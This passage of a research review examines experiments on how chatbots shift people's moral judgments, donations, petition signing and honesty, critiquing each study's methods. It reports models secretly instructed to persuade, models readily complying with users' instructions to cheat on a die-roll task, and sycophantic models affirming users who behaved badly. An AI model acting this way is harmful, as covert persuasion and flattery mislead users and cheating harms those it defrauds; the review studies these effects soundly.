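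The policy result is weaker evidence than the result on dilemmas. The researchers calculated these drops by combining the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations with the association between inclinations and opinions. That association is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but not to an inclination toward rules. Every policy was also a proposed change, so the researchers couldn't tell a moral objection from a general reluctance to change anything. They expected such reluctance because a person who worries about breaking rules may feel safer leaving things as they are.

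### Making people stricter and more lenient

In Lyu's experiments, each chatbot defended the same principle to everyone. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead had one chatbot argue against whatever each person had said. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class.

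After rating an act, each participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating. It argued for a stricter judgment if the rating was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above 5, and chose a direction at random if the rating was 5. For the other four acts, which served as controls, a chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. Participants rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

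| Acts | People | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the changes were slightly larger after two weeks. But regression to the mean could have contributed, because ratings chosen for being low tend to rise when people repeat them, and ratings chosen for being high tend to fall, even without any attempt at persuasion.

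Suppose a woman consistently believes that all eight acts deserve a 5, but her mood and stray thoughts randomly add or subtract 2 points each time she rates one. Her first ratings will be a mix of 3s and 7s. If she rates the acts again on another day, those she first gave a 3 will average 5, and so will those she first gave a 7. A chatbot that had argued for a higher rating after every 3 and a lower one after every 7 would seem to have changed her mind by 2 points in both directions, even though it had no effect. The control acts wouldn't reveal the error, because their overall average would be 5 both times.

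Real opinions are steadier than this, but regression could still explain much of the two-week result. If, for illustration, ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.7, a rating will move an average of 30% of the way back to the mean. With a mean of 5.6, acts that started at 3.19 would rise by 0.72 and acts that started at 7.48 would fall by 0.56. The observed changes were a rise of 1.48 and a fall of 0.67, so regression alone would account for about half of the shift toward strictness and more than four-fifths of the shift toward leniency.

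One of the paper's main measures, a "persuasion index", makes the problem worse. For the acts people discussed with the persuasive chatbot, a rise from 3 to 4 and a fall from 7 to 6 both count as successful persuasion. For the control acts, the rise counts as positive and the fall as negative, so they partly cancel out. Random movement toward the middle therefore raises the persuasive chatbot's score more than the control chatbot's.

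Teng and colleagues checked for the risk by comparing the discussed acts with control acts that had also started above or below 5. Over the five-minute conversation, ratings of the matched control acts didn't change significantly, while ratings of the discussed acts did, so regression is unlikely to have produced the whole immediate shift. But a person who has just chatted about cats can easily remember and repeat a rating from five minutes earlier, whereas someone who has spent that time discussing the act has a reason to rate it afresh. Fresh ratings tend to be less extreme, whichever way the chatbot argues. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a control chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side.

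The check provides much less evidence about whether the effect lasted. Between the conversation and the follow-up, control ratings that had started high fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered didn't fall significantly further. This difference means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, although Teng and colleagues treat it as evidence that the persuasion lasted. If the control ratings fell by half a point, for example, the chatbot's effect on leniency would have shrunk from about 0.5 points to less than 0.2. Testing whether the effect lasted requires comparing the total change from the first rating to the follow-up in discussed acts and matched control acts, which the researchers don't report.

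The experiment by Teng and colleagues is fairly good evidence that a five-minute conversation can immediately change a moral rating, but weak evidence that the change lasts. Lyu's first experiment is better evidence of lasting change because the direction of the chatbot's argument was chosen at random, not based on participants' first answers. Teng and colleagues could have randomized the direction for every act, as their chatbot did when the rating was exactly 5.

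Participants' views on how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved changed less reliably. The overall effect was small right after the conversation and undetectable two weeks later. People can apparently judge an act less wrong without wanting to treat the person who did it any differently.

### Advice with and without reasons

If chatbots change people's judgments through good arguments, their advice should have less effect without them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this with 1,269 people in May 2023. Participants considered a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before answering, they read advice that ChatGPT had given a few months earlier, when it still took sides on the question. The researchers varied whether the advice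 favored or opposed sacrificing one person to save five, whether it included an argument, and whether it appeared to come from ChatGPT or from an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then said pushing the stranger was right.

| Apparent source | Advice for, with argument | Advice for, no argument | Advice against, with argument | Advice against, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
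| Moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument had no significant effect, although people rated advice with an argument as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that gets them out of it, then find reasons for having followed it. Since everyone received advice, the experiment can't show what people would have said on their own, or whether advice in one direction was more persuasive than in the other.

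*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others, rather than dilemmas people rarely bring to a chatbot, such as whether to push someone off a bridge. In one conflict, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

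In the first experiment, with 189 people, answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after unselfish advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher rather than to ChatGPT made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second experiment tested whether people would stop listening to a chatbot that had already given them bad advice. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give useless answers to half of the 490 participants. When one of them asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. These participants rated the chatbot as much less trustworthy, but its later advice about the dilemma changed their answers about as much as it changed everyone else's.

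The third experiment varied the reasons given for the same selfish advice. Some of the 663 participants read sensible reasons for selling the laptop online. Others read only a recommendation, padded with a restatement of the facts, and a third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish option. The sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, a figure calculated from the average for both groups. The difference was not significant, though the reasons may have added a little. The absurd reasons moved answers 7 points toward the unselfish option.

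Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, checking it for obvious nonsense but not weighing its reasons closely. This fits the results well, but people may have paid more attention to reasons than the experiment could show. The restated facts included the extra $100, which is the main reason to sell the laptop online. In the trolley dilemma, it is also obvious that five lives are more than one. Both experiments show that spelling out reasons adds little when people can easily think of them. A mentor might be more persuasive when it raises something the person has overlooked.

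Four studies in *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) also suggest that people judge advice more than its source. They found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advice. When an AI and a human disagreed, people chose according to what each recommended and how helpful the advice seemed. Advice also led people to reverse decisions they had already made.

These results are awkward for supporters of AI moral mentors, who usually want users to reason better. If a bare instruction works about as well as an argument, a change in someone's answer doesn't show that they understood anything. It is more hopeful that people didn't follow the chatbot when its reasons were absurd, although bad moral advice is rarely so easy to recognize.

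### Two studies that resemble training

Most of these conversations were short and weren't meant to teach anyone. *Robots in the moral loop*, by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, describes a longer relationship. In a course on military strategy, 62 US military cadets were randomly assigned to work for three months with either a talking robot (41 cadets) or a human assistant (21 cadets). The assistant helped with simulated command tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. Because it didn't teach ethics, the study was more a test of whether a familiar teammate can sway a moral decision than of whether three months of moral guidance improves one.

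The cadets received moral advice only at the end of the study, when they faced an imaginary war and had to choose one of five outcomes. These ranged from the death of all the soldiers and no civilians (about 6 million deaths) to the death of all the civilians and no soldiers (about 4 million). Each cadet made a choice, received written advice from the assistant to minimize total deaths, and chose again. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

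After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, either toward fewer total deaths but more civilian ones or in some other way. The share was almost the same with the robot (49%) as with the human (48%), although in groups this small the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

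Tossell and colleagues call this a moral rebound, in which people reassert their own values after giving way to an advisor. Another explanation is that the cadets simply followed the latest advice. Everyone received both pieces of advice in the same order, and most had leaned toward protecting civilians from the start, so both explanations predict a return to the first answer. However, 19 of the 62 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they began, and only one finished less so. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell whether the cadets learned something about morality or only followed a trusted advisor. They also had no group that met its assistant for the first time on the last day, so they couldn't tell whether the three months mattered.

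*Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tested an online discussion system designed to teach ethics, with 45 science and engineering students in South Korea. Groups of three students joined three AI participants, which were programmed to stress care for others, duty, and practicality, while another AI program led the discussion. For about an hour, each group imagined designing a contact lens with a built-in camera. The students listed the people it might affect, wrote imaginary reviews by those people, identified the main problems and proposed solutions.

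The students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the session. Their ratings rose by d = 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and by d = 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Such large gains after a single session are a reason to look closely at the measurement, since both are more than three times the average gain in moral reasoning from ethics courses for scientists.

Shortly after listing groups that a product might disadvantage, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I am aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups". The exercise may have led them to give the answers they thought were expected (a demand effect), and they were rating their own awareness instead of demonstrating it. A harder test would have been to give them a new product and count the problems they noticed.

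The study also had no comparison group, so the two effect sizes reflect everything that happened between the questionnaires, including the AI participants, the other students, the scenario, the hour spent thinking about ethics, and having answered the same questions before. If awareness had improved by 1.2 in groups without AI participants, for example, the AI participants would have added only about 0.2. One student told the researchers, "Just having the chance to discuss ethics makes me more aware of ethical issues." If that is true of most students, an ordinary class discussion might have worked about as well. KiVa's pilot in Wales, which also lacked a control group, showed far better results than the later randomized trial.

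The students' ratings give some reason to doubt that the AI participants were responsible. Students rated their human partners higher than the AI participants for contributing to the discussion, offering distinct perspectives and influencing their thinking. They also complained that the AI participants agreed too readily with everyone. Still, the AI participants may have helped in ways these ratings don't measure, since students said the AI participants kept the discussion on topic and kept bringing up people whom engineers tend to forget.

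### Influence and improvement

The randomized experiments in this section are good evidence that chatbots can change people's moral judgments, but they contain hardly any evidence that the new judgments are better. Most of them weren't designed to look for improvement, which has to be measured against a standard other than the one the chatbot was programmed to promote.

Lyu's chatbots show the difference most clearly, because the same method made some people care more about rules and others more about consequences. The consequence-based chatbot plausibly improved people's judgment by teaching them to notice something they had neglected, since it didn't detectably weaken their concern for rules. But in the second experiment, the rule-based chatbot made people less sensitive to whether a harmful act did any good, and whether that is progress depends on which moral theory is right. The policy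 results have the same problem. If the estimates are correct, the chatbot reduced support for both torture and abortion rights, and few people would call both changes improvements.

A good teacher might also make a student stricter about some things and more lenient about others, so movement in both directions doesn't rule out improvement. But a teacher would choose the direction by thinking about the act, while Teng's chatbot based the direction on the person's rating. It would have told someone who rated the teacher hitting a student with a ruler a 3 that the act was worse than they thought, and someone who rated it a 7 that it wasn't so bad. This moves people toward the middle of the scale, which is an improvement only if the middle is the right rating.

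The laptop dilemma comes closer to having an agreed answer, since most people think a man should usually keep a promise to his uncle. The chatbot could make judgments about this dilemma worse. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22 points, compared with 15 for unselfish advice. This may be partly because people who start near the unselfish end of a scale have more room to move the other way. A persuasive AI mentor will not necessarily do good, and users who mostly follow advice that seems good enough depend heavily on whoever decides what the mentor recommends.

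Researchers could look for improvement in moral judgment without settling which moral theory is true. People who reason better should respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, notice considerations they had missed, and apply a principle consistently to cases they haven't discussed. These studies offer little evidence of such changes, except that people rejected absurd reasons. Even if people's judgment improved, their behavior might not change, since the effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated in chatbot experiments that measured both.

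## Chatbots that change donations, petition signing and honesty

In several recent experiments on whether chatbots change behavior, people could sign a real petition, donate real money, or lie about a die roll for profit. Chatbots instructed to persuade had large immediate effects on signing and donating. A chatbot that only gave advice about a donation had no detectable effect, and some uses of AI made people less honest.

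### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Each participant then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to get the participant to sign without revealing this aim. In the control group, the model discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

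Participants who said yes to the petition counted as signing only if they then opened a separate page, entered their first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the campaign, and clicked a button. Like the lunch receipts at Riverside, this measure records what people did instead of what they said they would do. The researchers passed the details to the petition site without keeping them, so they probably couldn't tell whether anyone had entered a false name.

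In the first experiment, which collected 8,000 responses in September 2025, the persuasive chat raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which collected 9,950 responses in March 2026, it raised signing by 19.7 points.

The first experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second used GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 again and added two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models. The effect was larger in the second experiment, but this doesn't show that stronger models persuade better, because the researchers also changed some of the petitions and most of the instructions, and the results were broadly similar across models.

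The chat seemed to have less effect when the action took more money or effort. In the first experiment, participants could donate any part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4 to the organization behind the petition. The chat raised donations by 4.9 percentage points of the bonus, or about 8p per person. Participants could also raise money for the organization by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p per click. The chat added an average of 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.

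At the end, participants could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The persuasive chat raised the share who left it with the organization behind the petition by 11.3 percentage points. Whether that was an improvement depends on which organization would do more good with the money, and the chat had presented arguments for only one side.

The control group never discussed the petition, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of spending seven minutes on the subject and being asked to sign. In the second experiment, all eight persuasive strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, so much of the effect may come from something they shared. A comparison group that read the campaign's own leaflet, with a written request to sign, would have shown how much the conversation added.

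### Facts that change opinions but add nothing to signing

Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the chat, so the researchers could check whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which compared 15 versions of the conversation (five models, each with three sets of instructions), the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

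These figures compare versions of the conversation, not individual people, so someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign. They suggest that a chatbot that changes opinions more than another won't necessarily collect more signatures.

By themselves, though, the correlations are weak evidence even for that. With only 15 versions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.55, and with eight it could be nearly 0.8. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so random error could easily hide a link with opinions.

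A direct comparison of the instructions is more convincing. In the first experiment, some models had instructions to supply facts and expert findings. Their conversations raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for conversations that used an instruction chosen at random from 200 other persuasive ones. Yet they raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the factual strategy changed opinions the most but had the smallest effect on signing (16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the rest). In both experiments, conversations focused on facts increased signing, but no more than the other conversations did.

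The likely reason is that opinions and signatures changed in different people. Support rose mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition before, whereas signing rose mainly among those who already had. For example, a stream of new facts may raise a man's support for a ban on facial recognition from 2 out of 7 to 3, but he still won't sign. A woman who starts at 6 doesn't need the facts. She hasn't signed because nobody asked her or because she never got around to it.

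The results for the other strategies fit this explanation. Helping people plan when and how to sign raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A strategy that let the model mix all the methods did best, at 23.7. In Rest's terms, the chatbots got more signatures by helping people act on a judgment they had already made than by changing that judgment.

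This doesn't mean that a chatbot could close the gap between judgment and action in every case. A student who copies an essay despite believing that copying is wrong can get a better grade, but a supporter who hasn't signed a petition gains almost nothing by not signing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the actions they measured required little of participants. They also acknowledge that they paid people to have the conversations; outside a study, many people would close the chat window.

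### Donations after a chat with an AI or a canvasser

In three experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI models changed people's minds more than professional canvassers or elite debaters did, four of whom had been world champions. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations that contained more factual claims changed opinions more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

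In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding how much to give, some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Others chatted with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

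People who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group (plausible range 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p more. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more than the control group (1.5 to 11.6). Claude outperformed the canvassers both because more people gave something (6.0 points more) and because those who gave donated a larger share of their bonus (12.9 points more).

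This was more than four times the increase in donations in the first petition experiment, perhaps because the models in that experiment were used to seek signatures and only Claude was used to seek donations. The canvassers had to type their messages and couldn't paste text, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do in person. The amount at stake was also small, and someone who gives away an extra 21p of an unexpected pound might not give an extra £21 of their own savings.

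In September 2026, the researchers invited back the participants from all four experiments. Those from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the chat and decided again how much to give. The table compares the immediate effects with the effects that remained at follow-up. The opinion figures come from the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again five to ten months after their conversations.

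| Outcome | AI, right after | AI, months later | Humans, right after | Humans, months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions (points on a 100-point scale) | 12.9 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4, not significant |
| Donations (points of a £1 bonus) | 21.3 | Not detectable | 6.6 | Not detectable |

At the follow-up, about a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions remained, while no effect on giving was detectable. This is good evidence that the effect on giving shrank a great deal, but not that it shrank more than the effect on opinions. If a seventh of the effect on donations had remained too, it would have been only 3 points, which the follow-up could easily have missed. The original comparison between Claude and the control group had a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and the follow-up's would be wider if some people didn't return.

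The fading of the effect is unsurprising, since Claude asked for one gift on one day and did nothing to build a habit. In Lyu's experiment, most of the shift in moral judgments remained after two weeks, but nobody knows how much would have remained after four months. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect.

### Advice about giving, and appeals written by AI

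The researchers in these experiments had given the chatbots a goal to pursue. People who consult a chatbot about a decision usually expect help in making up their own minds. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advice in an experiment with 572 people. Those making the decision were entered in a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize would go to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, which had been given the details of the decision but no instructions to encourage giving. Others discussed it with another participant or decided alone.

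Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (d = 0.92 and 0.91). But those who talked to ChatGPT chose to give an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect close to Claude's 21-point increase, which would have been about £20 here. The reported statistics imply that, compared with deciding alone, talking to ChatGPT changed the average gift by between £10 less and £1 more. One weakness is that people in the advice groups stated a preliminary choice before the conversation and may have felt bound by it, whereas people who decided alone chose only once.

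When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it accommodated the user's point of view. It affirmed what the user was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. A developer who tests a chatbot's moral views with a questionnaire may therefore learn little about the advice it will give to someone who wants to keep the money.

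Charities can also use AI to write appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared appeals by GPT-4.5 with appeals by people. Each participant saw six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, the average post by GPT-4.5 received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for posts by students trained in behavioral science. In the second, the figures were 13.3% for GPT-4.5 and 10.5% for ordinary Americans, who could win $10 if their posts raised the most money.

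These differences amount to less than a third of a cent per post. Participants saw both kinds of post on the same page, so the experiments show which posts received a larger share, not whether AI-written appeals would make people give more in total. To find that out, a charity would need to send AI-written appeals to some people and human-written ones to others.

The researchers also tested posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religious views. In the first experiment, tailored posts did not do significantly better than general posts, but in the second they received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general posts.

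### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

Researchers who study dishonesty often ask people to roll a die in private and report the result, and pay them more for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports average 3.5, so a higher average in a large group shows that some people lied.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, used this task to test the effect of advice. A report of 1 was worth £0.50 and a report of 6 was worth £3, though only a randomly chosen tenth of participants received the money. Before reporting, most of the 1,817 participants read a short text encouraging them to be honest or to lie. Some texts came from people and others from GPT-J, a small language model the researchers had trained on the human advice. The table shows the average reports of participants who didn't know whether a person or GPT-J had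 written their text.

| Advice | Text by GPT-J | Text by a person |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| To lie | 4.59 | 4.58 |

People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, about 0.5 above the honest average. Advice to lie raised that gap to 1.1, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice to lie made no difference (they averaged 4.61). *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reported the same pattern with GPT-2, an even older model.

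It is less certain that honest advice failed than that dishonest advice worked. The data are compatible with honest advice lowering the average report by up to about 0.3, which would remove more than half of the lying. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as that of the best honesty oath, which would also be about 0.3 here.

It is still plausible that advice to lie works better than advice to be honest. People tempted to lie may welcome an excuse, and participants who had read advice to lie rated lying as more common, more acceptable and easier to justify. People already know they should be honest, and they gain nothing from being reminded. Landes and colleagues likewise found that selfish advice changed answers more than unselfish advice did, though their participants were judging someone else's choice.

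GPT-J was far weaker than current models, and its advice was a single text of no more than 100 words. Later experiments used better models but tested different questions. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people read selfish or unselfish advice from GPT-4 or a person before choosing how to act. According to Maier and colleagues, the source of the advice affected how responsible people seemed for a selfish choice, but not how much others would pay to punish them. Maier and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice led to more generous behavior in economic games than AI advice did.

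None of these later experiments tested whether a strong model can persuade people not to lie. The donation experiment with Claude shows that AI can get people to do something good at a small cost to themselves, so the pattern with GPT-J isn't a general rule. But Claude was asking people to do more of something, whereas advice to be honest is meant to stop them from lying, and Conner and Norman found it harder to get people to refrain from a behavior.

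### Letting an AI do the lying

AI can also make people less honest without giving any advice. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a similar die-roll task with ten rolls, each paying up to 6 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others told a machine how to report for them by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data for the machine to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

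| How participants reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through example data | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. Honesty fell furthest when participants didn't have to spell out the lie. Turning a dial toward profit lets a person leave the details to the machine, while writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" makes the lie hard to deny. The 15% figure is strict because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, but the main findings also held when the researchers analyzed the size of the numbers reported.

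In a third study, the researchers tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people now instruct AI. Participants didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to, and about a quarter of their instructions were dishonest. But about half of the people who received an instruction to cheat fully refused, even though complying would have earned them more, while GPT-4 nearly always complied. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied far more often than people did.

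Developers have replaced all four models with stronger ones, which may refuse more often. A warning against cheating reduced compliance in the older models, but it worked best when it strongly prohibited the specific act and appeared next to the user's instruction. A general appeal to ethics would be easier to use, because nobody can list every way to cheat in advance. The honesty oaths that worked best on people also named the act or stated the rule.

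### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

An AI can also affect conduct by agreeing too readily with someone who has behaved badly. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models thousands of personal problems. On 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In the final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

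In one example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Forum members may be unusually argumentative, which would make any adviser look agreeable by comparison. But the human advisers in the lottery experiment, who came from the same pool as the people they advised, also affirmed people's plans much less often than ChatGPT did.

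Two experiments in the 2025 version tested how this affects people. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or frank. Participants then rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing or changing their behavior.

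| Flattering compared with frank AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The result for real conflicts, a drop of about half a point on a seven-point scale, matters more. But it measures only what participants intended to do. Nobody checked whether they later apologized, and the effect on actual apologies could be smaller.

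Everyone in these comparisons got a response from an AI, so we can't tell whether the flattering model made people less willing to apologize or the frank one made them more willing. The second would be good news for AI moral mentors. Some participants may also have been in the right in their own conflicts, in which case a model that told them so gave good advice. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because the researchers chose cases in which forum members agreed the person was in the wrong.

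The frank model was more likely to bring up the other person in the conflict and that person's point of view. This may be why people who talked to it were more willing to make amends, although the researchers didn't test that explanation separately.

Users are unlikely to correct the flattery themselves. In both experiments, they rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Stanford reports that they also rated the flattering and frank models as equally objective. Companies that train models on user ratings may therefore make them more flattering without intending to. The researchers found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" reduced flattery.

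### Following a chatbot's personal advice

The experiments on donations and lying asked people to decide within minutes. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, participants had two to three weeks to act on a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies and interests. The trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

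At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group. The 16-point difference doesn't measure the advice's influence very well, because the two groups received different kinds of suggestions, and trying a new recipe is easier than having a difficult conversation with a partner.

Some participants may also have overstated how much they followed the advice, because people like to seem consistent and nobody checked what they did. Still, participants weren't detectably less likely to report following advice with serious or irreversible consequences than advice about trivial matters, so the high rate doesn't seem to come only from easy suggestions. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the reported rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

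Following the advice didn't clearly improve people's lives. Those who had discussed a problem felt somewhat worse for a while than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference in well-being. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation could have helped a little, or neither. Among people who received advice, those whose chatbot had personal information about them reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot didn't.

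The trial didn't test ethical advice, and people have a stronger reason to follow suggestions about their own health or career than advice to be more generous or honest. This may partly explain why most of these participants said they had acted on GPT-4o's advice, while people who consulted ChatGPT about a £97 prize gave no more to charity than those who decided alone.

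## What the eight cases predict for an AI moral mentor

None of the chatbots in these experiments was meant to make someone a better person over months or years. Philosophers proposed AI systems for that purpose well before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Evidence from older kinds of ethics training can help check the benefits those philosophers claimed.

### What the philosophers propose

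Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe software that tells people which option best fits their own values. In their first example, someone who cares about the environment often throws empty cups in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what they are made of or which bin leads to a recycling plant. The advisor would look up these facts and tell her. It could also help a shopper find eggs that are really free-range, or an official decide whether an outbreak justifies a quarantine. If users couldn't state their values, the software would ask what they thought was right in various situations and work out rules from the answers. Experts would add basic filters to stop it from, for example, advising anyone to steal.

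The design borrows from philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, has no stake, feels no passion and is always consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, whereas the advisor's answer depends on the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu expect those principles to change as the user consults the advisor. A utilitarian whose advisor tells her to give away half her income might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. They write that the system would ideally be a moral adviser "and perhaps even persuader".

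In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object that such an advisor does the user's thinking for her. Their assistant would mostly ask questions, such as why the user believes something, what she means by a word, and whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict. It would also check her facts, tell her when her view departs sharply from common sense, and use sensors to warn her when she is too tired or hungry to decide well. She would always make the final decision, and the assistant would then advise her on how to carry it out. Lara and Deckers are even more opposed to machines that decide for people, partly because people disagree about which moral theory to build in, and partly because a fixed theory would prevent moral progress.

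They admit that their assistant can't correct the motives that keep people from acting well. But they think good arguments can change motives indirectly. They also think reasoning with a computer could influence a person's behavior more than any human advice, because people trust machines with a good record and would feel proud of a decision they had reached themselves.

Recent experiments give this prediction mixed support. People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than human advisers, but gave no more to charity after talking to it. Claude got people to give more than professional canvassers could, but it was instructed to seek donations. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI could improve people more effectively than human teaching only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves, instead of directly influencing what they do. The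 chatbots with the largest effects on conduct did not meet that condition.

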